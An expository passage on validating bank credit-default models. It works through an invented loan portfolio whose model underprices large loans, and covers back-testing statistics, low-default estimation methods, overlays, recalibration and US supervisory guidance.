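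### Judging the model by its use

Whether the hypothetical model is good enough depends on how the bank uses it. If the bank uses it only to rank applicants for $20,000 loans, the error on large loans has no effect. Weighting all loans equally is then the right way to measure performance, because the AUC counts pairs of applicants ranked in the wrong order, and each such mistake costs the bank about the same. Equal weighting also suits a check on how the bank treats applicants, since the harm of a wrongful refusal isn't proportional to the size of the loan.

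Counting loans equally also gives a much steadier result, because it draws on all 10,000 loans, while a balance-weighted result in this portfolio depends mostly on 100 borrowers. A single large default raises the defaulted share of the total balance by 0.7 percentage points. A bank that judged its model only by balance-weighted results could easily discard a good model after one unlucky year.

However, the model is unfit for setting the reserve on the whole portfolio. It is also unfit for pricing the large loans, because an interest rate based on a PD of 2% covers only a third of their expected losses. The bank could reasonably approve the model only for small loans.

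Both versions of the guidance support this conclusion, though neither calls for weighting errors by loan size. Under the 2011 text, which the FDIC later adopted, testing should show where a model performs poorly and cover the variety of products the model is intended for. A $5 million loan and a $20,000 loan are arguably different products, even if both use the same application form.

The 2026 text drops those passages but still ties performance to a model's business use. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies add that similar models can pose different risks at different banks, and they list recalibration among the remedies for material errors or persistent deviations. Recalibrating the average would leave nearly all of the $8 million shortfall in place, so a bank has to locate the error before choosing a remedy.

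Sudjianto and Zhang describe how validators do this. They break down a model's performance by segment, then look for the ranges of each input, such as loan-to-value ratio or credit score, where the errors are largest. If a model predicts low risk for everyone in a segment, they consider that it may be too simple for that segment. Applied to loan balance, the same method would lead a reviewer to the 100 large loans.

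The result also depends on how the bank defines its thresholds. Suppose it investigates whenever actual defaults exceed the prediction by more than 10%. With 303 defaults against a predicted 299, the invented model would pass. If the bank applied the same 10% limit to losses in dollars, the model would fail, because actual losses of $14.4 million are more than twice the predicted $6.4 million.

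## Finding errors when large loans are few

A bank with 100 large loans might see two default in one year and seven in the next, even if the risk hasn't changed. A reviewer who compares predicted with actual defaults therefore has to judge whether a bad year reflects a PD that was too low or bad luck.

The agencies leave the method to the bank, so the tests in this section come from professional practice. Neither the 2026 guidance nor the 2011 guidance names a statistical test for PDs. In the 2011 guidance, the agencies warned that tests often can't settle whether a hypothesis is true, and they asked banks to document both their choice of tests and their interpretation of the results. *Validation of Default Probabilities* quotes US agencies as acknowledging in 2003 that there was no generally agreed statistical test for banks' internal ratings.

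### Default rates by size band

The simplest check is to sort the loans by balance and compare predicted with actual defaults in each band. In a typical year in the invented portfolio, 297 of the 9,900 small loans default, as predicted, but six of the 100 large loans default when only two were predicted to.

The reviewer should choose the loan-size bands before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a cutoff afterwards that makes a model look good or bad. The reviewer should also sort loans by their balance on the date of the prediction. Borrowers in trouble often draw on their credit lines, so sorting by the balance at default would move defaulters into higher bands and make large loans look riskier than they are.

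### The binomial test

To decide whether six defaults are too many, a reviewer can assume that the PD is right and calculate how often chance alone would produce so many. If *n* loans default independently, each with probability *p*, the chance of *k* or more defaults is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of [*n*! / (*j*! (*n* − *j*)!)] × *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

If this chance is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the reviewer rejects the PD as too low. The test is one-sided because it checks only whether the PD is too low.

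With 100 loans and a predicted PD of 2%, the chance of five or more defaults is 5.1%, just over the limit. The chance of six or more is 1.5%, so the reviewer needs six defaults to reject the PD. If the true PD is 6%, the bank will see six or more defaults in only about 56% of years. In the other 44%, the model passes even though it understates the risk of these loans by two-thirds.

A test's power, its chance of catching an error, depends heavily on the number of loans. The table assumes a predicted PD of 2% and independent defaults.

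| Large loans | Defaults needed to reject | Power if the true PD is 4% | Power if the true PD is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 14% | 35% |
| 100 | 6 | 21% | 56% |
| 200 | 8 | 55% | 92% |
| 300 | 11 | 66% | 97% |

The same test is much more sensitive for the 9,900 small loans. If their true PD were 3.4% instead of the predicted 3%, the reviewer would reject the model in about 73% of years. Yet that error changes expected losses by only about $0.3 million, compared with $8 million for the error on the large loans, which the test misses nearly half the time. A bank that acts only on statistically significant failures will therefore tend to correct the PDs of its small loans first.

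### When borrowers default together

The binomial test assumes that one borrower's default tells the bank nothing about another's. In practice, a recession or a slump in one industry hurts many borrowers at once. A standard way to allow for this is to give each borrower *i* a creditworthiness score

*zᵢ* = √*ρ* × *y* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *uᵢ*

where *y* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and *uᵢ* is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The borrower defaults if *zᵢ* falls below a threshold that the reviewer sets to give the right PD on average. The asset correlation, *ρ*, measures how closely borrowers' scores move together. It is larger than the correlation between the defaults themselves.

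With an average PD of 2% and an asset correlation of 10%, the expected default rate is about 1.5% in a year when the economy is average and 6.7% when it is two standard deviations worse. Because of this variation, even if the model is correct, there is a 7% chance that six or more of 100 loans will default in a year. The reviewer therefore has to set the threshold at seven defaults to keep false alarms below 5%. If the true PD is 6%, the bank will reach that threshold in only about 37% of years.

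Adding more loans doesn't solve this problem. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, simulated portfolios with a correct PD of 5% and an asset correlation of 5%. The ordinary binomial test wrongly rejected the PD 22% of the time with 500 borrowers and 37% of the time with 10,000, because smaller deviations are enough for rejection in larger portfolios.

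Bad years also tend to follow one another. For 200 borrowers with a PD of 5%, a model passes the ordinary test if the default rate is no higher than 7.5%. Casellina and colleagues raise that limit to 10% for an asset correlation of 5%, and to 13.5% if economic conditions also persist strongly from year to year. They chose a version of the model that widens the range of bad outcomes, but don't claim it is more realistic than others. Raising the limit can restore the intended rate of false alarms, but it also lets more bad models pass.

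The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a collection of papers by supervisors' researchers, reports that tests that assume defaults are independent fail many sound models, while tests that allow for correlation catch only fairly obvious errors. It concludes that statistical tests alone can't adequately validate a rating system, although banks should still use them.

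Several years of data help, but less than the table suggests. Three years of results on 100 loans give 300 observations, but many are on the same borrowers in similar conditions. A reviewer can instead use the second-highest yearly default rate, so that a single exceptional year can't decide the result. For a PD of 1%, eight years of data and an asset correlation of 5%, Casellina and colleagues calculate a limit of 2.27% for that rate. When they simulated data in which adjacent years were similar, this test rejected correct PDs about 11% of the time instead of 5%. The limit also assumes a very large number of borrowers. In a band of 100 loans, one default moves the rate by a percentage point, so a reviewer would have to recalculate the limit.

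### When nobody has defaulted

Some portfolios have no defaults at all, and a PD of zero is plainly wrong. A reviewer can instead find the highest PD that is still reasonably consistent with the record. If *n* independent loans all survive, the upper bound at confidence level *γ* is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *γ*)^(1/*n*)

If none of 100 loans default in a year, the 95% upper confidence bound on the PD is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. A year without defaults is therefore consistent with a PD about 1.5 times the predicted 2%. With only 20 loans and no defaults, the bound is 14%. If two of 100 loans default, exactly as the model predicts, the bound is 6.2%, which is above the true PD in the invented portfolio.

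Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, extended this idea to portfolios in which a bank has sorted borrowers into grades but has recorded few or no defaults. Their method has four steps:

1. Rank the grades from safest to riskiest, and assume that the ranking is correct.
2. For each grade, make the most cautious assumption that the ranking allows, which is that its PD equals that of every riskier grade.
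3. Pool the grade with all the riskier ones, and count the borrowers and defaults in the pool.
4. Find the highest PD at which the chance of seeing no more than that number of defaults is at least 1 − *γ*.

The table gives the upper bounds at 95% confidence for their example of 800 borrowers and no defaults. The last two columns assume an asset correlation of 12%, and the five-year figures also allow for some similarity between neighboring years.

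| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers in the pool | One year, independent defaults | One year, correlated defaults | Five years, correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | 100 | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C (riskiest) | 300 | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

Correlation roughly triples the one-year bounds, because a year without defaults may have been a good year for all borrowers. Five years without defaults lower the bounds a great deal.

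The main criticism is that the method is too conservative. In a second example, three of the 800 borrowers default, a rate of 0.375%. Even at 50% confidence, the bounds for all three grades are above that rate, so the bank would expect more defaults than it has seen. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the bounds down to match the portfolio's actual default rate, but they concede that the estimates are then no longer conservative.

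The result also depends heavily on the confidence level. For grade C with no defaults, the one-year bound under independence ranges from 0.23% at 50% confidence to 2.28% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche favor moderate levels but leave the choice open. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) reports that practitioners use the method widely despite the criticism, and proposes an alternative that needs no confidence level. A Bayesian estimate starts with a view of which PDs are plausible and updates it with the data. In the simplest version, every PD from 0% to 100% starts out equally likely, and 100 independent loans without a default give an estimate of 1/102, or about 1%.

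A bank should be careful about applying the Pluto–Tasche method to the large loans in a mixed portfolio. Pluto and Tasche advise against using it for single grades in a portfolio that otherwise has plenty of data, because the bank would mix average PDs for some loans with upper bounds for others. They also expect it to add little to back-testing.

The assumed ranking is a more serious problem for large loans. The model in the invented portfolio rates large loans as safer than small ones, so a bank that accepts its ranking has to pool the 100 large loans with the 9,900 small ones. With 303 defaults among the 10,000 loans, the upper bound for the large loans is about 3.3%, little more than half their true PD. The method, which critics consider too cautious, would then greatly understate the risk of large loans. The bank should calculate their bound from the large loans alone and treat it as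 a measure of its uncertainty rather than as an estimate.

### Weighting the back-test by balance

A reviewer can also test the defaulted balance for the whole portfolio instead of the number of defaults. If *Eᵢ* is the exposure on loan *i*, *pᵢ* its predicted PD, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the test statistic is

*T* = [the sum of *Eᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*)] / √[the sum of *Eᵢ*² *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)]

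With many independent loans of similar size, a value above 1.645 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

In the invented portfolio, the model predicts a defaulted balance of $15.9 million, with a standard deviation of $7.0 million. The reviewer would reject the model if more than $27.5 million defaulted. In a typical year, exceeding that threshold takes at least five defaults among the large loans. If the true PD of those loans is 6%, this happens about 72% of the time. A test that counted defaults across all 10,000 loans would reject the model in only about 8% of years.

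The weighted test provides little more information than the binomial test on the large loans, because those 100 loans account for more than 99% of the variance. It is slightly more powerful only because it rejects at five defaults, while the exact binomial test requires six. The chance of five or more defaults under the predicted PD is 5.1%. The 1.645 cutoff is also unreliable when a few loans account for most of the variance. If one loan were $50 million, its default alone would make the model fail the test, even though a single default is poor evidence about a PD. A bank can set a better limit by simulation. It draws a random outcome for each loan from the predicted PDs, adds up the defaulted balances, repeats this 10,000 times, and sets the limit at the amount that only 5% of the simulated years exceed.

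Casellina and colleagues used a different weighting, based on exposure. They ran a binomial test on each grade of small and medium-sized business loans at 45 European banks from 2017 to 2024, then added up the exposure in the grades that failed. The ordinary test flagged 16.7% of the exposure, while tests corrected for correlation flagged between 2.9% and 3.5%. The researchers took the correlation values from earlier research because the period was too short to estimate them from the data, so a reader can't tell which figure is closest to the truth.

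A pass or fail result is a poor measure of the size of an error. For example, one grade had 9,493 borrowers, about €29 billion of exposure and a PD of 1.54%. It had 166 defaults, a rate of 1.75%, and the whole €29 billion counted as miscalibrated. A PD only 0.036 percentage points higher would have passed.

The exposure weighting also can't detect an error that affects only the large loans in a grade, because the test counts each borrower equally within the grade. A grade with 2,000 small loans and 20 large ones could pass easily even if the PD for the large loans was a third of what it should be, and all of the grade's exposure would count as soundly calibrated. US reviewers who adopt the method should first split each grade by loan size.

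### Searching for groups where the model fails

Size bands help find an error only if the reviewer already suspects that it depends on loan size. To search more widely, the reviewer can fit a small decision tree to the model's errors, which splits the loans where the gap between outcome and PD differs most. Sudjianto and Zhang also suggest clustering, which groups similar borrowers without categories chosen in advance. A cluster of borrowers with short credit histories and low scores, for example, might have unusually large errors. They recommend comparing training and test errors within each group, because small training errors and large test errors suggest that the model has overfit the training data.

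A decision tree can isolate risky large loans in real data. Glancy and Kurtzman used one to do this for large office loans, though they were looking for delinquency rather than a model's errors.

The search settings affect which errors the program finds. If it requires at least 200 loans in a group, it can never isolate the 100 large loans. If it looks for the largest total error in the number of defaults, it may select a slight error on thousands of small loans instead. A bank concerned about losses should also have the program search for dollar losses that the model failed to predict.

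A wide search will find groups that did badly by chance. Suppose a reviewer divides each of ten inputs into five bands and tests every combination of bands for each pair of inputs. There are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 groups. Even if the model is perfect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 56 of them. A developer can probably think of a plausible explanation for most of those 56, so having one is not enough to show that a pattern is real.

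Casellina and colleagues tested the PDs of European banks across 2,250 combinations of bank, grade and year. If every PD had been exactly right and defaults had been independent, about 113 would have failed by chance. The ordinary test rejected 301, but a test that assumed an asset correlation of 5% and strong persistence rejected only 83. That number alone is not evidence of widespread error, but some of the 83 PDs may well have been too low. PDs at these banks averaged about 1.5 times the default rates, so chance alone would probably have produced fewer than 113 failures.

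The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the reviewer tests each at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the groups at 5% or less. The correction also reduces the test's power. For 100 large loans with a predicted PD of 2%, the reviewer needs eight defaults instead of six to reject the prediction, and the chance of catching a true PD of 6% falls from 56% to 25%.

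The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The reviewer lists the groups' p-values (the chance of a result at least as bad if the PD is right) from smallest to largest, compares the *i*-th with *i* × 5% / 20, and flags every group up to the last one that meets its limit. Suppose the four smallest values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are larger than 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the reviewer flags two groups. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the first. Neither procedure corrects p-values that are wrong because the reviewer ignored a recession that hit every group at once.

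A search can also create groups that nobody listed in advance, which makes it hard to count the tests. The reviewer can search last year's loans for the worst group and test that group on this year's loans. Splitting a single year's loans in half also works, but it leaves only 50 large loans for the test, which then has a power of 35%. The reviewer can instead simulate many years in which the model's PDs are correct, run the entire search on each, and record the worst group found each time. If the actual worst group is no worse than the usual worst group in the simulations, the reviewer has no good reason to think it reflects more than chance.

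Correcting for multiple tests makes each test less likely to detect a real error, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the largest loans as just one of 1,000 groups. It is better to name them before the search as a group the bank will always test, and to apply the stricter standard only to the groups the program finds.

### Prediction intervals and what they cover

A reviewer may also ask for a range around each prediction. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend split conformal prediction, which works with any type of model. The developer fits the model to one part of the data and measures its errors on another part, the calibration set. With 999 defaulted loans in the calibration set, the developer of a model that predicts dollar losses would base a 90% interval on the 900th smallest error. If that error is $6,000 and the model predicts a loss of $10,000 on a new loan, the interval runs from $4,000 to $16,000.

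If the new loan comes from the same population as the calibration loans, the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual loss. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but it is an average over all loans. Suppose 1% of the loans are large enough to seriously damage the bank, and the interval misses the loss on every one of them. If it contains the loss on 91% of the small loans, overall coverage is still slightly above 90%, so the guarantee is met.

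The guarantee is even less informative for default itself. A conformal method gives a set of possible outcomes, such as "will repay" or "will repay or default". In the invented portfolio, predicting "will repay" for all 10,000 borrowers is right for 97% of them, but for only 94% of the large loans. This satisfies a 95% guarantee across the portfolio without distinguishing between any two borrowers. The method also does not give an interval for the PD, because the bank never observes a borrower's true PD.

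The bank can calibrate large loans separately, which gives them their own coverage guarantee. A 95% interval then requires at least 19 large loans in the calibration set. With 100, the 96th smallest error sets the interval's width, so the width depends on a handful of the worst cases. A recession can break the guarantee for any group, because new loans would no longer resemble the calibration loans.

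### Expert ratings and outside data

When defaults are scarce, a reviewer can compare the model's PDs with someone else's judgment of the same borrowers. A portfolio of 100 large loans provides 100 comparisons, even in a year without a default. If loan officers' grades imply an average PD of 5% and the model gives 2%, the reviewer can read the files on the loans with the largest gaps and find out what the officers considered that the model left out.

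The reviewer should compare both the order and the level of the model's PDs with those of the officers. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement in order, is the share of pairs that two ratings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A sample of 100 loans has 4,950 pairs, and if the model and the officers put 80% of them in the same order and 20% in opposite orders, tau is 0.6. A tau of 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order, but every PD from the model could still be a third of the officers' figure.

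A bank with too few defaults can also build a shadow rating, a model that imitates a rating agency's grades and can score companies the agency doesn't rate. The PD for each grade comes from the agency's default records. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warns that this works only if the bank's borrowers resemble the companies the agency rates. The PD for each grade can also shift from year to year if one rating follows current conditions and the other averages over good and bad years, even if neither rating is wrong.

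Pooled data from other lenders can provide actual defaults. Suppose a pool contains 2,000 loans of about $5 million with 110 defaults, a rate of 5.5%. If defaults are independent, a 90% interval for the PD is about 4.7% to 6.3%, which is strong evidence against a PD of 2% for such loans. The bank would then have to show why its own large borrowers are safer. It might have a good reason, such as stricter limits on debt, but it should be able to support it from its loan files.

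### Who has to prove what

The binomial test puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the model, since the PD stands unless defaults show that it is too low. With 100 loans, passing the test is weak evidence that the PD is right. Suppose a validator initially considers PDs of 2% and 6% equally likely and uses the limit of seven defaults that allows for an asset correlation of 10%. If the model passes after one year, the validator should still put the probability that the PD is 6% at about 40%.

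The bank could instead require the developer to show that the PD is below 6%. If defaults are independent and the significance level is still 5%, the developer could do so only if no more than one of the 100 loans defaulted. A model with a correct PD of 2% would meet that standard in only 40% of years. A bank that insisted on it would often reject good models, and would probably turn away sound borrowers or overcharge them.

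A few defaults are weak evidence against the model as well. Four defaults are twice as many as the model predicts, but they are only about 1.5 times as likely with a PD of 6% as with a PD of 2%. Six defaults are enough to reject a PD of 2% in the basic test, but even then the size of the error is very uncertain. If defaults are independent, a 90% interval for the PD runs from 2.6% to 11.5%. On $500 million of large loans with a loss of 40% on each default, that range implies an expected loss of $5 million to $23 million a year.

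It makes sense for the burden of proof to depend on how much money is at stake. For a $20 million pilot portfolio, a bank can reasonably keep the model until there is evidence against it. When 100 loans make up 72% of the portfolio's balance, the developer should have to produce evidence beyond a passed test, such as pooled defaults or a review of the loan files. The validator should also report, in dollars, the range of expected losses consistent with the data. If two of the 100 large loans default, the test would show no significant error, but the same data are consistent with an expected loss of up to $12 million, three times the model's prediction.

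## Repairing a model or limiting its use

Suppose the validator of the invented business-loan model reports that the model's 2% PD for the 100 large loans is probably too low, but can't tell from the bank's data by how much. The bank still has to answer loan applications, so it must decide how to repair the model and how far to rely on it in the meantime.

### From a finding to a decision

A validation can end in approval, approval with conditions, a decision to rebuild the model, or rejection. The 2011 guidance, which the FDIC later adopted, tied the choice to the severity of the faults. A bank was to stop using a model with significant deficiencies until they were fixed, or use it only under very tight constraints. If the bank couldn't fix the faults within the model's framework, it was to reject the model. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies lists adjustment,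 recalibration, redevelopment and overlays as possible responses to poor performance. It doesn't mention rejection, so a bank that wants that option has to put it in its own policy.

The sensible decision is to approve the hypothetical model for small loans and attach conditions to its use for large ones. With full approval, the bank would reserve less than half of its expected losses, while rejection would discard a model that is accurate for 9,900 loans. Rebuilding is worthwhile only if the bank can get data that the first version lacked, because a new model fitted to the same two defaults on large loans would have the same gap.

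The number of findings is a poor guide to how serious they are. Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models* examines inspections of euro-area banks' credit models from 2014 to 2020. Supervisors could make a bank hold extra capital until it had repaired its model. The number of findings in the most severe category explained the size of these add-ons, while the number of lesser findings did not. Severe findings were more common where the bank had broken rules on handling data.

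Conditions also need a deadline and someone to check them. At JPMorgan, a risk committee approved a new model of potential trading losses, but the magazine CFO reported that the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations. An internal group found that staff were running the model on error-prone spreadsheets, and the model understated the risk. The bank introduced the model in January 2012 and dropped it by May, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* (2013). Although this was a trading-risk model, the same thing could happen to a PD model that a committee approves on the understanding that someone will fix the data later.

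### Weighting the training loss by balance

One repair is to refit the model with each loan weighted by its balance. The program then minimizes

−(1 / the sum of *Eᵢ*) × the sum, over all loans, of *Eᵢ* × [*yᵢ* ln(PD*ᵢ*) + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − PD*ᵢ*)]

where *Eᵢ* is the balance on the date of the prediction. Using the balance at default would give defaulters too much weight.

In the invented portfolio, one large loan now counts as much as 250 small ones. This helps if the program had been fitting large loans less accurately to fit the small ones slightly better. But the 100 large loans now get 72% of the total weight, so an estimate of the overall default rate is only about as precise as one from 195 equally weighted loans.

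When loans are weighted by balance, a few large ones can dominate parts of the model. Suppose the data contain 500 restaurant loans of $20,000, of which 15 defaulted, and one restaurant loan of $5 million. With equal weights, the restaurants' PD is about 3% whether or not the large borrower defaulted. With balance weights, it is 2% if that borrower repaid and 35% if it defaulted. The lender could then turn down a restaurant applying for $20,000 because one unrelated company defaulted.

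Developers can reduce the effect by capping the weights or weighting by the square root of the balance. With square roots, a large loan counts as about 16 small ones, and the large loans get 14% of the weight. Changing the weights does not add defaults to the data, though. If only two large loans defaulted, a model flexible enough to treat large loans separately from small ones will still give the large loans a PD of 2%.

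### A constraint on size, or recalibration by size band

A monotonic constraint can stop the model from lowering the PD as the loan gets larger. Suppose the data show 297 defaults on 9,900 small loans and two on 100 large ones. The constrained model would in effect pool the two groups and give both a PD of 2.99%. The predicted loss on the large loans would rise from $4.0 million to $6.0 million, a quarter of the way to the true $12.0 million. The constraint reduces accuracy little on large consumer datasets but may reduce it more on company data. It also leads the lender to overprice large loans if those borrowers are in fact safer.

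Recalibration by size band corrects the level of the PDs directly. If six of the 100 large loans default and the model predicted two, the bank can shift the log-odds of every large loan by

ln(0.06 / 0.94) − ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −2.75 + 3.89 = 1.14

A large loan with a PD of 1% then gets 3.1%, and one with a PD of 4% gets 11.5%. The ranking among large loans doesn't change, and neither do the PDs of the small loans. The repair takes an afternoon, but its accuracy depends on a few defaults. After a lucky year with only two defaults, the shift would be zero.

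It also makes the PD jump at the edge of the band. If the band starts at $500,000, a business that asks for $510,000 gets a much higher PD than one that asks for $490,000, and applicants or their loan officers will soon notice. The bank can phase in the shift between, say, $300,000 and $700,000.

The 2011 guidance, including the version the FDIC later adopted, called for independent reviewers to check recalibrations and other adjustments. The 2026 text does not, but independent review is still good practice because the people who recalibrate a model usually want to keep using it.

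### A separate model or expert review above a size limit

The bank could instead stop using the model for loans above a certain size. On a $5 million loan, estimating a PD of 2% when the true PD is 6% understates expected loss by $80,000 a year. A credit officer's review might cost $5,000, which is easily worth paying. On a $20,000 loan, the whole expected loss is $240, so the same review would cost more than it could save.

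A separate model for large loans is harder to build because six defaults a year are too few to fit a boosted-tree model with dozens of inputs. The bank might be able to fit a logistic regression with three or four inputs, such as cash flow relative to debt payments and time until the loan is due, using data pooled with other lenders. It would then have two models to validate and maintain. Expert review is slower and less consistent than a model, and the bank should compare the officers' judgments with outcomes as it would a model's predictions.

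The limit should apply to everything a borrower owes the bank, or a loan officer could avoid it by splitting a $900,000 loan into two loans of $450,000. The Small Business Administration's main loan guarantee program has a similar size boundary. Under SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026), loans of up to $350,000 can follow a shorter underwriting procedure. If a lender later increases such a loan beyond $350,000, it has to meet the requirements for a standard loan.

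### An overlay for the large loans

An overlay adjusts a model's output without changing the model. Suppose two of the 100 large loans defaulted last year, as the model predicted. The 95% upper confidence bound on their PD is 6.2%, so the bank could add 6.2% − 2.0% = 4.2 percentage points to the PD of each large loan. The expected loss on these loans would rise from $4.0 million to 0.062 × 0.40 × $500 million = $12.4 million.

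The bank should document why it calculated the bound from the large loans alone and why it chose 95%. At 90% confidence the overlay would be 3.2 points, and at 75% it would be 1.9. The right confidence level depends on how much the bank stands to lose from a PD that is too low, not on the data, so the bank should choose it before anyone sees the result. Outside evidence can also help justify the overlay. For example, if a pool of similar loans at other lenders has a default rate of 5.5%, an overlay of 4.2 points looks reasonable.

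The bound assumes that borrowers default independently. With an asset correlation of 10%, it rises to roughly 12%. Banks in the euro area add a "margin of conservatism" to their PDs. Beyer and Kund divide this margin into allowances for flaws in data or method, for breaks such as a change in lending standards, and for estimation error. A confidence bound covers only the last of these, the error that comes from having few loans.

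The right overlay also depends on its use. Adjustments for model uncertainty in published accounts must comply with accounting rules, as the agencies noted in 2011. A loan reserve is an estimate of expected losses, so a 95% bound may be too high for it. The bank might use 6.2% when it decides whether to make a large loan, and the pool's 5.5% when it calculates the reserve.

An overlay should shrink or grow with the evidence. If next year also brings two defaults among 100 large loans, the bound for the two years together is about 4.5%, and the overlay falls to 2.5 points. This treats the two years as 200 independent loans, which overstates the evidence if the borrowers are the same. If the true PD is 2%, the original overlay would overcharge a $5 million borrower by about $84,000 a year, and good borrowers would go to other lenders.

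The table shows the expected loss predicted for the large loans under each remedy. The true figure is $12.0 million. The comparison assumes that a refitted model can give large loans their own PD.

| Remedy | If two large loans defaulted | If six large loans defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Refit with balance weights | $4.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Refit with an increasing constraint on size | $6.0 million | $12.0 million |
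| Recalibration by size band | $4.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Overlay up to the 95% bound | $12.4 million | $23.0 million |

Only the overlay brings the estimate near the true figure after a lucky year. After a typical year, the bank has enough evidence to recalibrate, and adding an overlay at the 95% bound would make the estimate nearly twice the true figure.

### When a cautious adjustment isn't cautious

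In the 2011 guidance, the agencies warned that an adjustment can look conservative without being so, for example when a bank picks an extreme point on a distribution it has estimated wrongly. Suppose the bank wants enough capital to cover the default rate on large loans that it expects to be exceeded only once in a hundred years. With a PD of 2% and an asset correlation of 10%, that rate is 8.2%, more than four times the PD. But if the true PD is 6%, the default rate will exceed 8.2% in about 23% of years, or roughly once every four or five years, even without the extra variation that comes from having only 100 loans.

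Adding a margin to all loans can do more harm than good. If the bank raises every PD in the invented portfolio by a quarter, the predicted loss goes from $6.4 million to $8.0 million, still far below the true $14.4 million. The small loans, whose PDs were right, now look riskier than they are, so the bank charges those borrowers too much and some leave. The large loans are still underpriced, and over time they would make up more of the portfolio.

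The agencies wanted banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, and suggested sensitivity analysis as one way to demonstrate it. They also warned that a bank may use conservatism as an excuse not to improve the model, and that users may discount the output if it is too conservative. For example, a credit officer who knows that every PD is 25% too high will learn to reduce it by a fifth. The 2026 guidance mentions overlays but unfortunately omits the warning, which matters because an overlay is often the quickest way to close a validation finding.

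### Enforcing the limits

Under the 2011 guidance, the staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use, the model inventory should list any restrictions, and internal audit should evaluate how the bank sets and monitors them. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies is more general. Under it, a monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems and regular assessment of a model's limitations.

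Sudjianto and Zhang recommend translating each possible harm into something the bank can measure, with a threshold for acceptable risk. For the invented model, whose reliable range ends at $500,000, the thresholds might be:

| What the bank measures | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total the borrower would owe | Above $500,000 | The system sends the application to a credit officer |
| Applications for $400,000 to $500,000 | Twice their usual monthly share | A reviewer looks for split loans and a change in the business |
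| Decisions in which officers overrule the model | More than 10% in any size band | A reviewer reads the files and compares outcomes |
| Defaulted balance | Above the limit that 5% of simulated years exceed | The bank validates the model again |
| Products or lending policy | Any planned change | A reviewer decides whether the model still applies |

Most of these signals appear long before any defaults do. By the time the defaulted balance crosses its limit, the bank may have been making underpriced loans for two years.

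In 2011, the agencies regarded a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed revision. Suppose officers approve 100 applicants to whom the model gave a PD of 10%, and only four default. If defaults are independent, luck alone would produce so few defaults only about 2% of the time, which suggests that the officers' decisions improved on the model. When officers reject applicants whom the model would have approved, the bank can't observe whether they would have repaid, but it can count the rejections and read the reasons. If officers turn down 30% of the large loans that the model rates as safe but only 3% of the small ones, the validator has good reason to examine how the model rates large loans.

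### Using a model before validation is finished

In the 2026 guidance, the agencies accept that a bank may have to use a model before validation is finished, for example because of an urgent business need. In that case, sound practice is to pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the people who rely on the model about those limitations, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use and closer monitoring.

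For a PD model, limits on use are much more useful than monitoring. Suppose a bank buys a small lender and needs a model for its customers within a week. Three months of close monitoring will reveal changes in the mix of applicants and some early missed payments, but hardly any defaults. If the bank caps new lending at $20 million until validation is complete, it can roughly estimate how much it could lose. If the model then predicts a PD of 2% when the true PD is 6%, the bank would underestimate its expected loss by $320,000 at an LGD of 40%.

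The 2026 text sets no time limit. In 2011, the agencies allowed temporary exceptions to normal validation but wanted other controls on them, such as a timeline for finishing the work. A bank would be wise to keep setting a timeline, because validation tends to lose its urgency once a model is in daily use.

### Published cases

Banks rarely publish what happens to their faulty models. Beyer and Kund note that a search of public sources turns up very few losses from faulty internal credit models, although supervisors' records contain far more. The best-documented US cases come from government-backed loan programs and an online lender.

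Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, ran an overlay for more than seven years. Its Desktop Underwriter system combines a statistical model of delinquency with fixed rules. *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1* explains that Fannie Mae limited borrowers' debt-to-income ratios in December 2009, partly to compensate for uncertainty in the model. Just before the rules changed in 2017, a borrower with a ratio between 45% and 50% needed savings worth 12 months of payments and a loan of no more than 80% of the home's value, even if the model approved the loan. The company had reason to distrust the model in that range because the economy was weak and many applications from 2006 to 2008 overstated incomes or left out debts.

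Fannie Mae lifted those extra requirements in July 2017, after refitting the model to loans made between 2000 and 2014 and adjusting for how its own past rules had affected which loans it bought. The new model penalized high debt-to-income ratios more heavily than the old one. In one of the company's examples, a borrower had a ratio of 48%, a 10% down payment, no savings and a credit score of 660. The old model approved the loan and only the overlay blocked it, but the new model did not approve it. An overlay should end this way, when the correction has been built into the model.

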